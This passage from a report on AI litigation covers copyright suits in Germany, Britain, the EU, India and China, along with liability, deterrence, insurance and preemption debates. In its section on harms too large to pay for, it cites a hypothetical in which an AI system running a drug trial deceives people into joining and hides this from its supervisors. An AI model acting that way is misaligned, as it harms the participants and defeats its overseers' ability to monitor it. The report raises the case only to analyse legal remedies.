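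In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a milder version that would preempt state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick path to a law.

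Proposals have since moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major ones, including one by Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws. One of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, while Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to shield developers from liability if they publish technical details about their models.

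If preemption returns, its wording will determine whether the suits against OpenAI can continue. A law that displaced only state statutes written for AI would not affect the Raine family's claims, which rest on product liability rules that apply to any manufacturer, or the suits state attorneys general have brought under general consumer laws. A law that displaced any state rule as applied to AI could end both kinds of suit, as the 2005 law ended cities' suits against gun makers.

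Copyright is already federal, so preemption would not affect it, but Congress could create a compulsory license like the one for piano rolls. At a hypothetical rate of $10 per work, licensing the 10.8 million works in the OpenAI cases would cost $108 million, compared with at least $8.1 billion in statutory damages if each work counts separately. According to the US Department of Justice, the president has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing without deciding when developers need a license. Developers would have little reason to join such a system while they can argue that they may train on works without paying. A ruling against OpenAI would give them a reason to join, and would give their lobbyists a reason to ask Congress for a low rate.

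## Courts outside the United States

If judges soften their rulings mainly to protect their own economy, courts abroad will probably be stricter than American courts with American AI companies. A ruling against OpenAI in the United States threatens an American employer, American investors and a supplier to the American government. A German ruling would threaten few German jobs, though German users could still lose a service they rely on.

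Legislatures abroad also differ in how easily they can override courts. In the override game, a court has more freedom when a new law needs the consent of many people who disagree. Boston's *Political competition and judicial independence* offers evidence for this idea from a sample of democracies, where courts tended to be more independent when more parties shared the legislature. A British government with a solid majority can override a court easily. In 1964 Britain's highest court held that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations the army had destroyed during the Second World War, and the next year Parliament cancelled the debt retroactively. Overriding a court is far harder in the European Union (EU), where the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has to propose any change to a law, and the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments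 then have to approve it.

### Governments and the EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, answers questions about EU law from national judges, and its answers bind courts in all 27 member countries. Governments appoint its judges to renewable six-year terms, which gives judges some reason to please their home governments. But the Court publishes no votes or dissents, so a government can't easily find out how its judge voted.

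Before the Court answers a question, national governments and the Commission can file their views. *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla 2008) used these filings to measure political pressure on the Court. It covered rulings on 3,176 legal questions from 1987 to 1997, recorded which side each government supported, and gave more weight to governments with more votes in EU lawmaking. The Court was more likely to rule for the side with more government support. The link was stronger when a government was a party to the case, which the paper interprets as a sign that judges also fear defiance. The Court relies on other governments to press a losing government to comply, so it runs a greater risk of defiance when it rules against one with many allies.

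Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *How the European Legal System Works*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the threat of override was not credible. The voting rules help explain why. Until 1995 the bloc had 12 members with 76 votes, and a law on the common market generally needed 54. Germany, France and Britain together had 30, so to override a ruling they all opposed, they needed 24 more votes and a proposal from the Commission. Stone Sweet and Brunell also argued that defying the Court brings it more cases, because defiance gives people a reason to sue. In their account, the Court uses the governments' filings to learn which policies most countries already accept, and then makes the others conform.

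A correlation between governments' filings and court rulings fits both accounts, but it could also arise because the governments are right about the law. They helped write it, and when ten of them agree on what a directive means, they may have the better argument.

Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin (2016) addressed this problem in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, using cases from 1997 to 2008. They found that the Court's rulings correlated strongly with governments' positions, beyond what the legal merits explained and in a way that fit the threat of override. They added that judges are uncertain how governments will react and sometimes misjudge the risk. This is better evidence of political influence than the 2008 study provided, although no one can measure legal merit exactly. If they are right, an AI company benefits only when governments take its side. A government whose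 country has many publishers and no large AI developer might well file against it.

Georg Vanberg argues in his account of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that public support protects a court only if voters can tell when politicians are ignoring it. In 1995 the court struck down a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every elementary-school classroom, and Bavaria passed a law that kept the crosses up unless parents objected on serious grounds. Voters could easily see this evasion, but evasion is much harder to notice on technical subjects, and Vanberg found the court less willing to strike down laws on complex ones. German judges might therefore be cautious about striking down a law on how the state uses AI. The theory applies less directly to suits against private companies such as OpenAI.

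### GEMA's suits against OpenAI and Suno

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court concluded that the model must have memorized the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that storing a song in a model's parameters counts as copying it. EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns, but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping the works themselves. It also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers, rejecting the company's argument that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts.

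The court ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics, disclose how it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages in an amount to be set later. It also refused OpenAI a grace period to comply. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

The ruling covers only nine songs, and OpenAI pointed out that it did not affect its millions of German users. But the same reasoning would apply to any other song a model has memorized. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, though removing them from the model is much harder. GEMA wants licenses, however, and has proposed charging AI providers 30 percent of their net income. If OpenAI lost its appeal, it would probably have to pay, but users would keep ChatGPT.

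GEMA won again in the same court on July 31, 2026, against Suno, an American company whose program writes and performs songs from short descriptions. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public, and in the songs it produced. Suno had trained the model in the United States, so the judges applied American law to the training and spent 30 pages on fair use. They found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, and they ruled against the company. Judge Alsup had also refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated copies, but he found the training itself to be fair use.

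A German court has barred Suno from copying six songs or training on them without permission, and has ordered it to disclose its profits. The court was willing to judge what an American company did in America, but its order covers only those six songs. It has not set damages, and the judgment is not final.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, a London judge decided that an AI model did not contain copies of the works used to train it. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the London company that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training the model on its photographs. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped its claim over training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

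Getty's main remaining argument was that the finished model was itself an illegal copy. British law forbids importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held on November 4, 2025, that software can be such an article. But she found that Stable Diffusion does not store Getty's photographs, so it could not be a copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over watermarks that appeared on some pictures made by early versions of the model.

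Smith let Getty appeal because the question was new and important and could affect software well beyond AI, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. She refused to let Stability appeal the trademark finding and refused Getty's request for a penal notice, a formal warning that disobeying the order can bring punishment, according to Montagnon's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

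The appeal matters to developers that have never trained a model in Britain. If a model can be an infringing copy, a company that trains one in Texas and sells it in London could be liable in Britain. If it can't, a developer can avoid most British copyright claims over training by training abroad.

The courts in London and Munich may have disagreed more about the facts than about how to treat AI companies. ChatGPT printed whole lyrics on request, which is strong evidence that the model stores them in some form. Popular lyrics appear on thousands of web pages, so they occur many times in training data, while a particular stock photograph may appear only a few times.

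### Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice took up its first generative AI case after a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) traces the dispute to a 579-word article about a pop singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company says Gemini reproduced such articles for users without permission. A Budapest court referred the case in April 2025, and the Court heard it in March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*).

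On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that, as a rule, the exception for text and data mining allows developers to train on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Abogado General Szpunar*, 2026). An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes an answer before the judges decide, and the proposal does not bind them.

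Szpunar was stricter about Gemini's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini searches the web and builds its reply from what it finds. He thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini gets around a paywall, or if its reply reuses an article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Reporting the facts alone would be lawful. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

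Szpunar's opinion goes against Google on Gemini's news answers, but his view of training would help every developer in Europe. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) covered the opinion as a loss for Google. Google could comply by writing shorter summaries or paying publishers, without rebuilding a model. In the OpenAI cases, the Wikimedia Foundation proposed to Judge Stein a similar split between training and outputs.

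*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) begins with the disruption that AI causes, describing generative AI as raising basic questions about the future of industries and people who live by selling content. Szpunar thinks copyright law can deal with only a small part of the consequences. An American judge who worries about disrupting entrenched industries might likewise consider newspapers, which were established long before AI companies.

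Some scholars fear that a strict ruling would help the biggest companies. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a group of copyright academics warned that a rash decision could leave Europeans renting AI from foreign multinationals, without settling how to pay creators. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar relied on 34 assumptions about the market and gave no source for 18 of them. The most important assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. If they can't, a legal right to refuse may earn them little, because a publisher that refuses could lose readers to one that agrees.

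The judges were still deliberating in early December 2026. Their answer will bind the Hungarian court and any other EU court that faces the same question, so it could influence GEMA's cases on appeal.

### India and China

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI, an American company, in the Delhi High Court. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes Justice Amit Bansal's ruling as the first in India to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright, and calls it a narrow escape for OpenAI.

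Judges in China have been more open about protecting the industry. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a Chinese company whose website let users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court told the company to block such pictures and awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It did not order the company to delete Ultraman images from training data, because the company had not trained the model. The judges wrote that generative AI was at an early stage and that courts should not burden its providers too heavily. They were openly avoiding disruption, but the defendant was small and the industry was young, without many people depending on it yet.

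### The EU's cases against Google

In EU competition cases, the Commission decides whether a company broke the law and what it must do, and the courts review that decision, so EU judges do not have to design a remedy for Google, as Judges Mehta and Brinkema did. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using Android to protect its search engine and ordered it to stop tying its apps together. The General Court, the EU's lower court, reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice upheld that sum in July 2026, according to SCL's *CJEU upholds Google's €4.1 billion fine in competition law case*. The Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over search advertising in 2019, but the General Court cancelled that fine in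 2024. In 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology. None of these decisions ordered a breakup. EU law caps these fines at 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and the original Android fine was under 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue that year, so even severe fines were not ruinous.

### Whether courts are stricter with foreign companies

The AI rulings seem at first to support the idea that courts favor companies from their own country. In another German case in the table, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that built the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION won in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025.

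| Case | Defendant's home | Result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | United States | Lost on nine lyrics | On appeal |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich | United States | Mostly lost on six songs | Not final |
| Like Company v. Google, EU | United States | Opinion allows training but restricts some answers | Awaiting judgment |
| ANI v. OpenAI, Delhi | United States | Narrow escape | First Indian ruling on training |
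| Kneschke v. LAION, Hamburg | Germany | Won | Upheld by an appeals court |
| Getty v. Stability AI, London | Britain | Mostly won | Before the Court of Appeal |
| Ultraman, Guangzhou | China | Small award and a duty to filter | Decided in 2024 |

The two companies that clearly lost were both foreign, and no domestic defendant lost badly. But the same Munich court ruled against both, and the same plaintiff brought both suits, choosing songs a model was likely to have memorized. LAION collected pictures for research and did not sell a product that could repeat them. Getty lost its strongest claim against Stability because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, a reason unrelated to Stability's nationality.

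The law also differs. American fair use lets judges weigh public benefit broadly, while European exceptions list permitted uses and leave judges less room to do so. A European judge who rules against OpenAI may be applying a stricter statute without considering the company's nationality. The same interpretation would also bind Mistral, a French developer of language models, so a judge can't easily write a rule that hurts only American companies.

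European competition cases weaken the hypothesis further. EU courts cancelled fines of about €1 billion each against the American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, while the Commission fined a group of mostly European truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016. Strictness toward American companies can also hurt European economies, since it may provoke retaliation. President Trump threatened trade measures in response to the 2025 Google fine.

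Foreign users also depend on American AI, which makes the comparison harder still. A German hospital that runs on an American model would suffer as much from a shutdown as an American hospital would. None of the AI rulings abroad has ordered a shutdown, so they don't show whether a foreign court would accept that harm. They show only that some judges will order an American developer to change its product or pay when most users would hardly notice.

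A GEMA suit against Mistral over the same lyrics in the same Munich court would be a much better test. If Mistral's model reproduced the lyrics and the judges excused the company, it would be hard to rule out its nationality as the reason.

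## What litigation can do to hold AI companies to account

No court in the United States or abroad has yet taken a major AI model away from its users. How much that matters to plaintiffs depends on why they sue. A lawsuit can compensate someone for an injury, deter a company from causing more injuries, prohibit a practice, reveal hidden facts, or set a precedent. Judges who soften their rulings to avoid disruption weaken some of these functions far more than others.

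### What judicial caution weakens

Fear of disruption does fairly little to limit compensation. The $6 million that a Los Angeles jury awarded against Meta and Google threatens neither company, so a judge who worries about the economy has no reason to cut it. Small claims usually fail for other reasons. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes the obstacles for someone who gets bad advice from an AI legal service. The terms of service often waive the provider's liability, and proving fault takes technical experts and costly discovery. Many providers are also young companies that could not pay even a fraction of the damage if a systematic error hurt thousands of users. Fear of disruption matters only when claims add up to a sum that could ruin a large company, as in the *Engle* tobacco case.

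Judges' reluctance to disrupt an entrenched industry limits prohibition more than other uses of litigation. An injunction can take a product away from its users, and under the *eBay* test, judges must consider the public interest before granting one. Judges have prohibited small things, such as ChatGPT's use of nine German songs. They have the most reason to refuse an order that would stop a company from releasing a powerful model.

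Disclosure depends much less on how the case ends, because discovery comes before trial. A judge can let a suit go forward without yet threatening anyone's product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

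A settlement can end disclosure early. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to emerge. Other nuclear plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Companies can also avoid creating the evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that a test that finds a danger also helps prove the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers a reason not to look for risks that hardly anyone else currently has the expertise to find.

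Judges' caution is more likely to limit precedent than disclosure, because one ruling can affect a whole industry. But precedent can also matter without a sweeping ruling. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already have legal force, since American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and not just by what was common. A jury could find one developer negligent for skipping a precaution that its rivals have published.

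In negligence cases, judges can openly protect an industry by ruling that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to keep Covid-19 from spreading through workers to their families, partly because such a duty would burden businesses and the community. The same court could eventually rule on the San Francisco suits against OpenAI. Ramakrishnan wants strict regulation of AI but thinks judges may have to dismiss many negligence claims early so that developers do not withhold models that benefit the public.

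### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a practice causes $10 billion of harm, and there is a 20 percent chance that a court makes the company pay for it. For the company to bear the whole harm on average, damages must reach $10 billion ÷ 0.2 = $50 billion when a court does award them. If courts stop at $5 billion because they fear a larger sum would ruin the company, its expected cost is 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion, a tenth of the harm.

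That difference changes what the company does. If a $2 billion redesign would prevent the harm, the company will pay for it when it expects to lose $10 billion, but not when it expects to lose $1 billion. Delay weakens the incentive further. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $5 billion due in ten years costs about $1.9 billion today, so the expected cost falls from $1 billion to about $390 million.

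Law professor Weil (2024) notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the expectation of liability shapes companies' decisions, whether or not courts ever award damages. If companies widely believe that no judge would ruin an important AI developer, deterrence could weaken before any judge rules. That belief may be wrong, since Judge Alsup certified a class that exposed Anthropic to about $72 billion in damages.

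Punitive damages could in principle supply the missing money. Adding $40 billion to $10 billion in compensation gives a ratio of four to one, within the single-digit limit the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm*. But the Court later barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and the chance of paying is often so low because victims never sue. Bad publicity makes up part of the difference. Ramakrishnan quotes a review of several studies that found the risk to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose in court.

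### Harm too large to pay for

Even a judge willing to make a disruptive ruling can't collect more than a company has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, choosing among safety programs that cost different amounts. The table shows the cost of each program plus the expected loss under strict liability, which makes the developer pay no matter how careful it was.

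| Safety program | Program cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Because the developer can lose at most $5 billion, it picks the basic program, although the comprehensive one would be best for society as a whole. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a careful developer owes nothing. If courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the basic program would cost it. If courts demand the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability,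 so it chooses the basic program and risks bankruptcy. In this example, a moderate standard protects the public better than a demanding one.

Liability can also make a developer more reckless if it has already caused more harm than it can pay for. The developer may take bigger risks while the lawsuits continue, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that an AI developer in financial trouble would race even faster to build more powerful systems.

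Weil would make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened, because they would be unable to pay after an actual catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

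Existing law makes such an award difficult, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness and this award would be 200 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen. If it chose 0.02 percent, the award would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and would do so before the system had failed in a way that revealed the danger. He thinks state courts have the power to change the rule, but he would prefer that legislatures do it because courts may move too slowly.

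He also concedes that the proposal fails if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, or if the measures that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* likewise asked whether the plan would discourage only small incidents. The proposal would also strengthen the incentive to hide evidence, since a company that reported a near miss could owe billions for it.

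Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can reach dangers that no one knows how to prevent. Weil thinks it can't, because a court couldn't name a precaution the developer failed to take, and so favors strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned this way in 2014 about a drug that was too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's behavior was impossible to prevent. The developers have all said they took reasonable care.

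### How companies avoid precedents

In a 1974 article, the law professor Marc Galanter explained why large organizations tend to do well in court even before impartial judges. He called them repeat players because they face the same kind of case repeatedly. Most of their opponents are "one-shotters", who may sue once in a lifetime and care mainly about the result of that case. A repeat player also cares about the rule the case sets, so it settles the cases it would probably lose and fights the ones it would probably win. The published opinions then favor it.

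Suppose a family has a 70 percent chance of winning $5 million from a chatbot developer, and a precedent in the family's favor would cost the developer another $200 million in later cases. The claim is worth 0.7 × $5 million = $3.5 million to the family, while the developer's expected loss is 0.7 × $205 million = $143.5 million. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both sides better off. The family can collect several times what it would expect at trial, but later families get no precedent to rely on. The Garcia settlement fits this pattern, although its terms are secret.

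Some plaintiffs are repeat players too. GEMA, the German music rights society, will keep licensing songs, so a precedent is worth more to it than one payment. State attorneys general and law firms with dozens of similar clients also have reasons to care about precedent, though each of the firms' clients may prefer the money.

Arbitration clauses keep many disputes out of court. A user who accepts one must take any complaint to a private arbitrator, whose decision creates no precedent and usually stays private. The clauses often forbid class actions too. Yu and Hutson list arbitration clauses among the defenses that repeatedly end AI cases before a judge considers the harm. But a company can't easily use them against people who never accepted its terms, such as a novelist whose books it copied.

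Software contracts usually disclaim liability as well. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods in the mid-20th century but still enforce them for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. This makes Judge Schulman's decision on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service more important. Delay also helps large companies, because a family suing them usually runs out of money or patience first. All of these obstacles would remain even if judges were willing to make disruptive rulings.

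### What reaches federal court

Yu and Hutson's survey of federal opinions shows how closely outcomes follow existing statutes, and it also records what the cases were about. Their team searched GovInfo, the government's online archive, for opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages and found 727. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central. The team developed categories by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-5 model sort the remaining cases. When the researchers checked 50 of these at random, their agreement on the subject of each case was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

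| Subject | Opinions | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the litigation itself | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% |

The largest group of opinions has little to do with holding AI companies to account. Most of them deal with a party that had filed AI-generated text. Part of the growth in AI opinions since 2023 therefore probably comes from people using chatbots to write court papers. Amir and colleagues see some promise in this use of chatbots. In their example, an airline refuses to refund a $50 ticket, and the passenger gives up because a lawyer would charge $500. An AI adviser might charge $10. But a court may penalize the passenger for false citations he had no way to spot.

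About 40 percent of the other 342 opinions concern intellectual property, and many of those cases were between AI companies. Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the 342, and 37 were class actions. Only 44 involved generative AI, although 25 of these came in 2025.

The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms, has a very different mix of problems from the 342 opinions. Safety failures and malfunctions make up 26 percent of its incidents, and disinformation and mass surveillance make up 8.5 percent, but neither group has a matching category in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up 15 percent of incidents but only 6 percent of opinions. By contrast, the incident category closest to intellectual property contains two of nearly a thousand incidents.

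Yu and Hutson suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Some discrimination claims require proof of intent, which is hard to find in an opaque algorithm. Section 230 blocks other claims. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the statute barred claims over Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, so no court decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks. Negligence law generally requires an actual injury, so it doesn't cover near misses. Plaintiffs therefore tend to sue over how a company collected data or advertised its product, where statutes are clearer and may set damages in advance.

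The survey covers only federal opinions, so it misses settlements, private arbitration and the San Francisco suits over ChatGPT. It also misses opinions that use the word "algorithm" without mentioning artificial intelligence.

### Regulation, insurance and state enforcement

Regulators can act before anyone is injured by a new model or depends on it, so regulation of new models is less exposed to entrenchment than a lawsuit that takes years. Regulation is instead exposed earlier, when politicians write the rules. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that focused on AI companies' liability. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the law limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people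 or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law.

Schwarcz and Wolff defend the law because mandatory reports would produce data that insurers and governments lack. Weil doubts that regulators can write good safety rules, since no one yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and thinks companies would look harder for new safety methods if they expected to pay for failures. Ramakrishnan argued in a 2024 newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but by 2026 thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

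Mandatory insurance would give insurers a financial stake in how safely AI companies operate. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimates that no single company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, so insurance would do more to make smaller developers careful. Trout wants insurance to be required only for catastrophic risks, ideally through an insurer that the developers own together. Nuclear plant operators set up a similar arrangement after Three Mile Island. Their insurer covers only members of an industry body that inspects every plant, and the inspections affect each plant's premium. But the arrangement also depended on regulation, because the industry body once needed the federal regulator's help to force out a plant owner's top executives.

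Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers relied on questionnaires and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so companies got little discount for better security. Lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes kept the findings of investigations off the record, which works against disclosure.

Lenient courts also give insurers less reason to charge AI companies for the harm they risk causing. In the earlier example, if courts award no more than $5 billion, an insurer expects to pay $1 billion and has no reason to charge for the other $9 billion of harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a state report, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability. A government rescue would weaken insurance further. Trout notes that companies have less reason to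 be careful if they expect the government to help them after a disaster, and that administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security.

State attorneys general avoid several obstacles that stop private plaintiffs. A state never accepts a chatbot's terms of service, so an arbitration clause doesn't bind it. If it sues over misleading advertising, it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Most states also have no major AI developer whose jobs and taxes a lawsuit would put at risk. Their independence may weaken after they win, as it did for the states that sued tobacco companies once the yearly payments began. State enforcement seems less exposed to entrenchment than federal enforcement at the start of a case, but possibly more exposed ten years later.

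### Suing early, for more, and in more places

If judges grow more cautious as more people depend on an industry, plaintiffs should sue before that happens. The quick injunction against Napster supports this. But early plaintiffs often lack evidence. The authors who sued Meta had no proof that AI-written books had reduced their sales, and lost. An early defeat on appeal can also protect the whole industry. Plaintiffs can lower the risk by starting with a small defendant that few people depend on. The Third Circuit's ruling against one such company, Ross, now binds trial judges in three states, even in cases against the largest developers, although those developers will argue that a search tool is different from a chatbot. It is largely too late for early suits over chatbots, but there may still be time for suits over newer products, such as agents that spend a user's money.

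Plaintiffs can also ask for remedies that scale with either the number of wrongs or the company's ability to pay. Damages per copied work or per violation do the first. They gave book authors enough leverage to obtain $1.5 billion from Anthropic, but once the total threatens a company's survival, the company has a strong reason to settle before an appeal, and a judge has a reason to cut the award. A royalty on revenue does the second. At 2 percent, Anthropic would have owed $80 million a year at its mid-2025 revenue rate and $400 million at the rate it reached by March 2026. Even a cautious judge could order that, much as a court set a royalty on Toyota's hybrid cars. A royalty suits copyright claims better than claims over deaths, because it lets the company continue what it was doing.

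Filing in many courts makes a strict ruling from at least one judge more likely. If each of nine courts had an independent 20 percent chance of ruling strictly, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent. The real figure is lower, because judges read each other's opinions and may share worries. This works best for claims under state law, such as the nine states' suits against OpenAI, because each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. American copyright suits all fall under the same Supreme Court, so copyright owners who want a ruling from a court it doesn't bind have to sue abroad, as GEMA did.

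A company sued in many courts can respond by settling with everyone at once, as Meta did with 47 states, or by asking Congress for a single federal rule. Each victory by a state would make that request more urgent, and Congress has granted a similar request from gun makers.
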